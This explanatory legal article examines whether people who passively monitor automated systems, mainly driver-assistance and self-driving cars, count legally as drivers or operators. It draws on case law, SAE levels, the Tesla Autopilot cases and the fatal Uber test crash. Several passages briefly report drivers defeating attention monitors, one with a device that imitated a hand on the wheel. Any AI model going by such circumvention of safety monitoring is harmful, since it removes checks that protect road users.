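# Does passively monitoring an AI system legally count as operating it?

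## What the law means by operating, and why it asks

Passive monitoring means watching an automated system, with some power to intervene, while giving it no input. Many people now do it for a living, and others must do it to use a product they own. The law has no settled name for these monitors. Depending on the country and the statute, a monitor may count as the system's driver, its operator, the author of its decision, or none of these.

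Three people each spend an hour monitoring an AI system, and nothing goes wrong. One sits in the driver's seat of a truck that drives itself along a highway. Another sits at a support desk for robotaxis, the driverless cars that carry paying passengers, and receives no queries from the cars. A third watches a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software without approval at each step, work through a task on a screen. None of them touches anything. It is hard to say whether any of them has operated anything, partly because nobody designed the role with the law in mind. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes the point that drivers of cars with driver assistance changed from controllers to supervisors as manufacturers brought products to market, without legal or ethical deliberation.

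### Five purposes

"Operating" has no single legal meaning because legislators and courts use it, along with "driving" and "deciding", to settle five questions: who needs a licence and must be fit for the task, how long a person may work, whom to punish, who pays for harm, and whose decision something was.

Licensing and fitness rules are meant to ensure that anyone who might have to take over is sober, trained and able to see, so it makes sense for them to cover a person who never takes over. US states have nonetheless differed on licensing. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), Tennessee, Massachusetts and California required the operator of an automated vehicle to hold a driving licence, and North Carolina did not.

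Limits on working time guard against fatigue, and people aren't resting while they watch a system alertly. A regulator can therefore count that time as work without blaming anyone. But a broad definition that is harmless in a working-time rule can send someone to prison when a criminal court uses it to judge their past conduct.

Compensation doesn't always depend on identifying an operator. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that under a British Act of 2018, the insurer compensates the victim when an automated vehicle causes injury while driving itself, so the victim need not prove that anybody was driving. The question of who made a decision arises mostly outside driving. For example, if a bank's software refuses someone a loan, that person may have a right to challenge the decision because no human made it. That right may or may not still apply if a human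 glanced at the result.

One person can therefore be an operator for one purpose and not for another on the same facts. Definitions also differ from place to place, and *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary that compares them, gives no single definition of "operator". In California the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage. In Nevada it is only the person who engages the technology, whether or not they are present. In Texas it is the automated driving system (ADS) itself while engaged, meaning the hardware and software that can do the whole job of driving in at least some conditions, though traffic citations generally go to the vehicle's owner or to the company with the commercial authorisation. In Switzerland the operator is a human who supervises a driverless vehicle from a distance, so monitoring is part of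 the definition. Someone in Nevada who monitors the system but did not engage it is not its operator.

### Acts, omissions and the duty to act

The legal distinction between acts and omissions matters when someone has done nothing for an hour. An act is something a person does, such as steering into a cyclist, while an omission is a failure to do something, such as not braking for one. Courts readily impose liability for harmful acts, but they do so for omissions only where the person had a legal duty to act. In England and most US states, a stranger who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond commits no crime, but a lifeguard on shift who does the same may be guilty of manslaughter. Germany and France punish bystanders who fail to help in an emergency, but for a separate and lesser offence.

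A duty to act can come from a statute, a job or contract, a close relationship such as parent and child, or having created the danger. For monitors, it usually comes from the job. In *R v Pittwood*, an English case of 1902, a railway gatekeeper left a level crossing open and went to lunch, and a train killed a man who was crossing with a hay cart. The gatekeeper argued that he owed his duty only to the railway company that employed him. The court rejected this argument because the company paid him to protect the people who used the crossing, and he was convicted of manslaughter.

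Classifying someone as a driver can also mean that their failure to act is no longer treated as a separate omission. In ordinary legal language, a motorist who fails to brake has driven carelessly, and the failure is part of the driving. If a statute makes the monitor a driver, a prosecutor doesn't need to look for a separate duty, because every driver already has one. But if the software is the driver under the statute, the prosecutor has to find the monitor's duty somewhere else, perhaps in the employment contract or the company's safety procedures.

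Civil law has a similar requirement in the duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable care. A claimant in negligence has to show that the defendant owed this duty, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and so caused the harm. A failure to act breaches the duty only if the duty included acting. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, argues that a person who answers a machine's request for a decision must take due care over the answer, whatever their job title. Koopman adds that a computer is not a legal person and has no established duty of care to other road users, so if a company puts the computer "in charge" of safety, nobody owes that duty. This is an argument about what the law should recognise, and courts have not settled it. Susanna Gallun, a lawyer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Yoshida, in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, that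 statutes which define the ADS as the driver leave the status of remote assistance legally unclear. Koopman also accepts that human attention gives out, which matters a good deal for monitors, and that it is unjust to make a scapegoat of someone whose employer set up a job in which a mistake was inevitable.

The monitor seldom has the money to pay for a serious injury, but the employer usually does. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not itself at fault. It applies only if the employee committed a wrong, so a rule that the monitor had no duty to act can deprive the victim of this easier claim. The victim must then show that the company was itself careless or that the product was defective. Gallun describes this shift from claims based on a driver's fault to claims about products and enterprises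 where a statute names the ADS as the operator. Koopman told Yoshida that product claims are too expensive and unlikely to end well for individual victims.

### What engineers count as driving

Much of the vocabulary in automated-driving law comes from engineering, particularly from *J3016* (2021), a classification of driving automation by the standards body SAE International. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) call it the prevalent taxonomy, though they found a mismatch between what it offers and what its users understand and need.

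Its central term is the dynamic driving task, which covers all the real-time work of driving in traffic. J3016 lists six parts:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- monitoring the driving environment, which means detecting and classifying objects and events and preparing a response
- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals

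In J3016, the dynamic driving task includes watching the road but not choosing the destination or the time of travel. The standard defines a driver as someone who performs part or all of that task in real time, so a person who only watches the road while a Level 2 system steers and brakes is a driver.

The levels divide the work as follows.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when the system cannot go on | Person in the driver's seat |
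|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System, in limited conditions | System | Person in the seat | Fallback-ready user |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System | System | Passenger |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System | Passenger |

For a monitor, the important step is from Level 2 to Level 3. A Level 3 user need not watch the road but must stay receptive, meaning able to respond when the system issues a request to intervene or the vehicle has an obvious failure, such as a burst tyre. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even if they haven't been monitoring it. This "fallback-ready user" becomes a driver on taking over.

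The manufacturer's design determines these roles, regardless of what people actually do. A driver who neglects the road is still the driver, and a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user. This is useful to a lawyer who wants to hold people to their duties. It works badly for test vehicles, because a Level 4 system under test remains Level 4 even while a test driver has to supervise it and intervene. The test driver's work is close to a Level 2 driver's, but a court that inferred the duty from the level alone would treat the test driver as a passenger.

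SAE J3016 gives reasons not to use its terms as legal definitions. It calls its levels "technical rather than legal", notes that "operate" and "driver" may mean something else in law, and leaves "operator" undefined. It also avoids the word "control", because "actual physical control" and "ability to control" can have distinct legal meanings that bear little relation to engineering. Even so, the Utah Legislature (2019) adopted a definition of an automated driving system that matches SAE's almost word for word.

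### Watching, assisting and driving from a distance

J3016 separates remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver performs at least part of the dynamic driving task, or the fallback, in real time and has authority to overrule the automated driving system (ADS) on steering and speed. When the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage, a remote assistant gives it information or advice, for example that the object in the lane is an empty bag, and the ADS continues driving. The standard has no separate role for someone who only watches a video feed.

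Others have filled that gap in conflicting ways. In *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, Hans and Walter (2025) describe the remote monitor as an observer who cannot take over any of the driving. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) deny that monitoring is a separate form of remote operation. They argue that watching needs an objective, so it belongs to either assisting or driving, and they distinguish those two by where the vehicle uses the human's input. Driving software senses, then plans, then acts. If the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, the human is assisting; if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators, the human is driving. Having a steering wheel on the desk doesn't settle the question, since turning it might only inform the car that a shadow ahead is not an obstacle. The test is clear when a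 person sends input, but it cannot classify a monitor who sends none.

The definition from BSI, Britain's national standards body, does cover such a person (BSI, 2023). It counts any one of several activities as remote driving, including steering, braking, accelerating, and monitoring the driving environment from beyond line of sight "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". Under that wording, a person who watches for an hour, ready to brake, has been driving remotely for an hour. BSI's March 2022 version still followed SAE. The new text draws on advice to the British government from the Law Commission, a law-reform body.

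Koopman distinguishes roles by who has to notice a problem. A supervisor must watch continuously and step in even without a request from the vehicle. A decider answers requests and need not watch in between. Someone on standby waits to take up one of the active roles. This division seems the most useful for legal purposes because it depends on what the job requires, which a court can usually establish from rosters, training material and instructions.

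### Five facts

Lawmakers and courts repeatedly consider five facts when deciding whether a person monitoring a system is operating it: where the person is, whether they can intervene, whether they must watch, whether they gave any input, and whether they have authority over the system.

US federal vehicle safety standards define the driver by location alone, generally as the occupant who sits immediately behind the steering control, according to *Automated Driving Roles*. This test is easy to apply unless the vehicle has no steering wheel. The Utah Legislature combined location with input, defining a "conventional driver" as someone who is on board and manually brakes, accelerates, steers or changes gear. A person who sits in the driver's seat without touching the controls meets the location requirement but not the input requirement.

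Input also raises a question of timing. Someone who starts a system and then watches it for an hour gives it no input during that hour, but starting it is enough under Nevada's definition. The same may be true of someone who gives a coding agent instructions and then watches it work.

The ability to intervene and the duty to watch often go together, but neither implies the other. A robotaxi passenger may have an emergency stop lever within reach but no duty to watch the road. A worker told to watch twenty video feeds and phone a colleague if something looks wrong has a duty to watch, but can't intervene directly. Ability is also a matter of degree, since a brake is of little use to someone who has half a second to press it.

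Authority is the right to overrule the system or order it stopped, as distinct from the physical means to do so. A person monitoring the system may have a stop button but need permission to press it. The manager who gives that permission may be able to take a whole fleet off the road, yet never look at a screen.

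## Drivers who let an assistance system steer

Four of the five facts that decide whether someone is operating a system clearly hold for a motorist using Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed. The motorist sits in the driver's seat, can brake at any moment, has a duty to watch the road and has authority to overrule the system. The fifth fact is input, which the motorist may not give for many miles. Defendants in traffic cases have argued that this lack of input meant they were not driving. American courts had to answer that argument in cases about cruise control, long before cars could steer themselves.

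### Cruise control and speeding

Police radar in New Jersey clocked Milton Packin at 69 miles per hour where the limit was 50. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey in *State v. Packin* (1969), Packin said he got his cruise control repaired early that morning, set it at 50 and did not look at the speedometer again. He said that the car "took off", and that he had noticed the speed and was stopping, or had stopped, when a state trooper flagged him down. He argued that he was not driving the car, and that if he was, he had at least meant to keep to the limit.

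The court rejected both arguments. Speeding required no intent, so Packin's good intentions were no defense. The court also held that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still "driving" it, and is responsible if the device fails to do what traffic law requires of the motorist. Otherwise, anyone could avoid the law by delegating a task to a machine. Packin had relied on a Minnesota decision, *State v. Kremer* (1962), which cleared a driver who went through a flashing red light after his brakes failed without warning. The New Jersey court distinguished that case because Kremer had no opportunity to correct the fault, whereas Packin "had but to touch the brake", so Packin's liability rested partly on his ability to intervene.

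In *State v. Baker* (1977), the Court of Appeals of Kansas upheld the speeding conviction of Keith Baker, who had driven at 77 mph in a 55 mph zone. Baker wanted to prove that his cruise control had stuck while accelerating, and that he had hit the off button, hit the coast button and tapped the brakes, none of which worked immediately. The trial court excluded this evidence and fined him $10. The appeals court accepted that a driver has a defence if the car speeds because of something unforeseen that the driver neither caused nor could prevent. It held that Baker's malfunction did not qualify, because cruise control is a device to which a driver voluntarily delegates some control, not an essential part such as the brakes or throttle. It also noted that he had apparently managed to stop when the police told him to. The court thought the evidence might have reduced his sentence but could not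 excuse him.

*Baker* is less favorable to the motorist than *Packin*, and its distinction between essential and optional parts is less convincing for automation that comes with the car and switches itself on. Kansas repealed the speeding statute in 1996, according to the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, but the reasoning about delegation did not depend on the specific speed limit. Both cases concerned strict liability, under which the prosecution need not prove intent or carelessness, so they don't establish that a motorist should go to prison for a machine's mistake.

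### Actual physical control

Baker also argued that he was not the "driver", because the Kansas definition referred to "actual physical control" and the car had stopped responding to him. The court rejected this in a sentence. "Actual physical control" matters more in drunk-driving law. Many US states punish a drunk person who either drives a vehicle or is in actual physical control of it, so the police can step in before the car moves. The rule can apply even if the car can't move. In *State v. Smelter* (1984), a Washington appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who sat drunk at the wheel of a car that had run out of fuel.

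Courts do not convict everyone found drunk in a parked car. In *Atkinson v. State* (1993), Maryland's highest court reversed the conviction of a man whom police found asleep in the driver's seat of a lawfully parked vehicle, with the key in the ignition and the engine off. The court reasoned that some people use a car only as shelter, and that the law should not discourage people who are too drunk to drive from doing that instead of driving. It told judges to consider whether the engine was running, where the person was sitting, whether they were awake, where the key was, whether the headlights were on, and whether the car was in the roadway.

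The factors on this list would weigh against a drunk person who sits in the driver's seat with a Level 2 system engaged. The car is on and moving through traffic, and the wheel and brake are within reach. If being able to set a parked car moving can amount to actual physical control, being able to stop a moving car should too. Applying the offence here would also serve its purpose, which is to keep drunk people away from controls they may have to use. Being asleep makes little difference, because a person in a moving car is not merely using it for shelter. A prosecutor could also borrow the reasoning of *Packin* and charge the person with driving. The phrase "actual physical control" is hard to apply only if the drunk person has left the driver's seat and cannot reach the pedals.

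### The sleeper in the passenger seat

Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) describes a man in China's Zhejiang province, surnamed Wang, who switched on his car's assisted driving after drinking and used an illegally installed device to defeat its monitoring. The device imitated a hand on the steering wheel, according to The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026). Wang then moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped near its destination and blocked the road, and passers-by called the police. In September 2025 a court convicted him of dangerous driving, sentenced him to a month and 15 days in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan (about $580). He did not appeal.

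On 13 February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published the decision as a guiding case, a precedent it selects for other courts. Guo Feng, a former judge quoted by the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, describes guiding cases as "de facto binding". The question was whether Wang could be guilty of dangerous driving when he was not physically controlling the car, as Evelyn explains in *China's top court rules drivers liable even with assisted driving activated* (2026). The court ruled that an assistance system cannot replace the human as the driver.

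How broadly this applies depends on which of the court's statements one follows. Cao (2026), in *China sees drop in traffic cases in 2025, clarifies driver liability*, quotes the court as holding that drivers who activate assistance "still perform the driving task", which would cover every user. The court also said, more narrowly, that people who use unauthorised accessories to get round the monitoring remain the driver even without physical control, which was enough to convict Wang. Another Chinese court has since convicted a drunk man who stayed in the driver's seat. Internet Info Agency's *Wuhan's First Drunk Driving Case Involving L2 Driver Assistance System* (2026) reports that he fell asleep with Level 2 assistance on and the car stalled at an intersection. He had 212 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, above the criminal threshold of 80.

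Wang's car would have had no driver under US federal vehicle standards, which define the driver by seating position. The Chinese court relied on who had switched the system on, as Nevada's definition does, and on who still had a duty to watch. The ruling concerns punishment and nobody sued a manufacturer, so the statement that such drivers bear "full" responsibility does not settle who pays when an assisted car injures someone.

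### A manslaughter charge in California

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S left a freeway in the Los Angeles suburb of Gardena with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, engaged. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Kevin Aziz Riad, who drove for a limousine service, was at the wheel (Fortune, *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000*, 2023). A Tesla engineer later testified that no brakes were applied (The Truth About Cars, *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*).

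Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad in October 2021 with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported for the Associated Press that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in which the motorist was using partial automation. The counts alleged gross negligence. Unlike ordinary carelessness, gross negligence in California requires that the defendant acted in a way that created a high risk of death or serious injury, and that a reasonable person would have known this.

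Riad pleaded not guilty and later changed his plea to no contest, which allows a court to convict without a trial. He faced more than seven years in prison, but in June 2023 the judge sentenced him to probation. Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation* reports a term of two years, and The Truth About Cars reports that the sentence included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service. In December 2023 the court ordered him to pay just over $23,000 in restitution.

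*People v. Riad* is a weak precedent because Riad never stood trial, so no court decided whether relying on Autopilot amounts to gross negligence or whether the system's design should reduce the driver's blame. The case does show why it matters whether someone is classified as the driver. Because Riad was the driver, prosecutors did not have to prove a separate duty to brake and could treat running the red light as very bad driving.

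Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023) reports that experts took the charges as a warning that people who use such systems could face prosecution. The widow of one victim thought probation too lenient, but she blamed Tesla as well as Riad. A criminal verdict against one person cannot assign blame to both. Both families also sued Riad and Tesla in civil court, where a jury can divide the blame.

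### How a Florida jury divided the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his 2019 Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Angulo and the estate of Benavides sued Tesla in a federal court in Miami under Florida product-liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products or inadequate warnings. They argued that the car was defective because Tesla had not used geofencing to stop Autopilot from working on that road, Tesla had not fitted a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and the automatic braking did not respond to hazards outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

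Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's pretrial opinion also mentioned a 2016 marketing video in which Tesla told viewers that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". The footage later proved to be staged.

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had one hand on the wheel and his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla added that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee had neither read nor followed its warnings. *Benavides v. Tesla* is an imperfect test of passive monitoring because McGee was giving the car input by pressing the accelerator.

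The jury reached its verdict on 1 August 2025. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, calls it the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. According to the investor site Fintool, jurors assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. In Florida, each responsible party generally pays only its own share of the compensation, so Tesla owed 33% of the $129 million total, or $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the amount it owed to about $243 million.

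In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July.

Part of the appeal concerns whether Florida's cap on punitive damages, three times the compensatory damages, applies to the full compensatory award or only to Tesla's share. The trial court used the full $129 million, which gives a cap of $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that only Tesla's share counts, which would lower the cap to $127.71 million. It cites a tobacco case in which the jury awarded $300,000 in compensatory damages and found the company half responsible, and the Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive damages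 with the company's $150,000 share.

Tesla's supporters would prefer to remove the punitive award entirely. The Chamber relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case because the system was state of the art and Tesla had warned against misuse. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This seems weaker than the argument about the cap, because the jury's percentages divide responsibility for the harm, while punitive damages depend on how badly a party behaved. A company can behave very badly and still deserve the smaller share. The Chamber also asks the court to reverse the finding that Tesla was liable at all. If it does, the case will no longer be an example of shared liability.

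### Who is to blame for inattention

Level 2 drivers have to watch the system constantly. A system that steers well makes this difficult because it leaves them little to do, and experiments on attention suggest that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* argues that these drivers carry the legal and moral responsibility without the information, training or control they would need to meet it. It cites US government guidance which accepts that a good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to an average driver, although a Level 3 driver does not have to watch constantly. It also draws on interviews with 103 Tesla users. Some misunderstood the check for hands on the wheel, and some knowingly evaded it.

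Critics call marketing that presents assistance as autonomy "autonowashing". They complain that manufacturers encourage drivers to trust the car and then blame them for trusting it. The lawyer for the *Benavides* plaintiffs told the jury much the same about the word "Autopilot", according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*.

The Chamber of Commerce replies that everyone knows a driver has to look at the road. It argues that if the car had lacked Autopilot, nobody would have expected Tesla to warn people against speeding through a stop sign while searching for a phone. The Chamber also predicts that manufacturers will leave out assistance features that save lives if including one exposes them to liability for not including more.

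The reply has some force against the claim about warnings but less against the claim about design, because a car that steers itself lets the driver look away for longer, and the manufacturer knows this. In December 2023, after a two-year federal investigation, Tesla recalled more than 2 million vehicles to fix the system that checks whether drivers are paying attention. Donald Slavik, a lawyer for one of the Gardena families, told Fortune that the recall would probably have prevented that crash if it limited Autopilot to controlled-access highways. Florida law judges a product by what was known when it was made, so a recall in 2023 doesn't prove that a 2019 car was defective, but it counts against the idea that drivers alone are responsible for staying attentive.

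Apportioning fault answers part of the objection. A jury can find both that the driver should have watched the road and that the manufacturer should have done more to keep him watching. But victims can receive much less than the headline award. McGee's 67% share of the *Benavides* compensation is about $86 million, which very few motorists could pay, and Tesla does not have to cover it. Apportionment also doesn't help a driver in a criminal court, which cannot convict him of only a share of manslaughter, though a judge can pass a lighter sentence because the system was badly designed.

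*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal by the legal scholars Rachum-Twaig and Perl to change the driver's legal role instead. They would make the human a "supervisor" whose liability depends on whether the system gave adequate alerts and information. By contrast, a Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, Electrek reports, but it died in committee in March 2026.

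These disputes cast little doubt on the driver's own status. Even the jury that held Tesla liable assigned two-thirds of the fault to McGee. A person with a duty to watch the road is the driver of a Level 2 car, however little they touch the controls, whether the case concerns speeding, drunk driving, manslaughter or compensation. The manufacturer may be liable alongside them. The person's status depends on the duty to watch, and British law provides for immunity from driving offences only once the person in the seat no longer has that duty.

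## The safety driver in the fatal Uber test crash

Companies that test self-driving cars employ safety drivers to sit at the controls and take over if the automation makes a mistake. On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was doing this job for Uber in Tempe, Arizona, when the car she was monitoring killed Elaine Herzberg. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) calls Herzberg the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Arizona prosecuted Vasquez but not Uber.

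### The last six seconds

The fullest public account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil actions for damages.

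Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system (ADS), which had been driving for 19 minutes. It was night, but the road had street lighting. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's data and its inward-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
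| About 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Reclassifies her as a stationary vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
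| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a stationary bicycle | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the "bicycle" will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
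| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it lost the record of her movement, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's lane.

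The car's failure to brake also resulted from Uber's design. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than about 0.7 g, or for a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second so that it could rule out a false alarm and the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the maximum braking the software allowed could still prevent a collision after that second, the car braked hard. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

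Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the Volvo's brakes could not prioritize between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British centre, physically re-enacted the crash with a dummy on a closed course. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

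### From two operators to one

When Vasquez began training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, and the other sat alongside with a laptop and recorded how the system behaved. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both tasks to one person, who recorded events on a dashboard tablet. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers.

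Uber told the NTSB that the tablet had made the second job simple enough to combine with the first, and that the change let it run more cars. Some employees told Wired they had heard the purpose was to spread labour costs over more miles, which Uber denies. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, said his colleagues were "very uneasy" about the change. On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put the second person back.

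Besides spotting hazards, the second person had discouraged phone use, since people are less likely to play with a phone when a colleague is sitting next to them. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. Vasquez's supervisor told investigators that he had never reviewed a video of her.

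### What Vasquez was looking at

In the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent almost 11 minutes, or 34% of the time, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

The NTSB concluded that the safety driver was looking at her personal phone. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had played a television programme throughout the trip. She had told investigators that she was attending to the dashboard tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it near the time of the crash.

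Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), later argued in *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the prosecutors, that she was only listening to the programme, *The Voice*, and that Uber allowed this. They said her personal phone was on the passenger seat and the phone near her right knee was her work phone, on which Uber required operators to follow a stream of messages. According to the letter, the phones can be told apart in the video by their cases, one black and the other gold.

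This differs from what Vasquez told the NTSB in 2018. She said then that her work phone was on the passenger seat and her personal phone was in her purse. The change weakens the explanation but does not disprove it, because the streaming records show only that the programme was playing, not that she was watching it. No court heard both sides' evidence on this point. She was looking away from the road whether she was reading her employer's messages or watching the programme, but she would be much less to blame if she was reading the messages.

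### One indictment

The Maricopa County prosecutor's office passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because it had worked with Uber before. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, replied in a letter of 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons. Under Arizona law, a company can be guilty of a crime that its senior managers authorised or recklessly tolerated, so a prosecutor could at least have examined whether the decision to use a single operator met that test. Polk returned the file to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when.

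A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty the next month, CKOM reported. A conviction would have carried four to eight years in prison. A grand jury decides only whether probable cause supports a charge, and it normally hears only the prosecution's evidence. According to Kratter and Morrison, a detective testified that Vasquez had looked towards her right knee at least 166 times and that she could easily have avoided the collision if she had not been watching television. The defence objected that this was false, and the prosecutors answered that they did not have to put every alternative theory to a grand jury.

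The case ended in a plea agreement on 28 July 2023. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to The Independent. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, explains that the offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

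### How bad watching became a crime

After the crash, a police officer asked Vasquez whether she was the driver. "I'm the operator," she said. Uber used that title for the job, but it did not determine her legal status.

The prosecution treated Vasquez as an ordinary distracted driver. Allister Adel, then the Maricopa County Attorney, said in a statement quoted by Phoenix New Times that people who get behind the wheel have a responsibility "to control and operate that vehicle safely". If Vasquez was driving, the law was fairly simple. Arizona's traffic code requires drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and forbids them to view television images. Her failure to brake would count as part of her driving, much as running the red light did for Kevin Aziz Riad in California.

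It is harder to say whether she was driving. California's testing rules define a "test driver", but Arizona relied on executive orders from its governor. A 2015 order required only that someone inside or outside the vehicle direct its movement if necessary. Another, signed 17 days before the crash, required developers who tested with a person on board to follow the state's traffic laws. Because that order addressed developers, it was still arguable whether the person in the seat was driving.

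The engineering levels do not help much, because Vasquez's job was to watch the road all the time. The NTSB describes Uber's system as intended for Level 4, at which the person in the driver's seat is a passenger. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classifies the car as Level 3, and asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly when the system has neither stopped nor warned them. If Vasquez had been a Level 3 user, entitled to look away until the car asked for help, she plainly could not have been expected to respond, because the alert came a fifth of a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

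If a court had held that the software was driving, the prosecution could still have argued that her job gave her a duty to act, as a railway gatekeeper's job did in *R v Pittwood*. Uber's procedures required operators to monitor the road, keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. This argument would have avoided the question of who was driving, but made Uber's instructions and working conditions more central to the trial.

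Under either theory, negligent homicide in Arizona requires criminal negligence. The defendant must have failed to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that failure must be a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the situation. Inattention can meet this standard, so the prosecution did not have to prove that Vasquez knew she was likely to hit someone.

Arizona Revised Statutes' *Endangerment; classification* (2023) defines endangerment as "recklessly endangering another person with a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury". Recklessness normally requires that the defendant knew of the risk and ignored it, so the charge demands a more culpable state of mind than negligent homicide does. But the prosecution does not have to prove that the driver caused a death. That would have been useful to both sides, because the defence could also point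 to the software and to the pedestrian, who had crossed in front of the car with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

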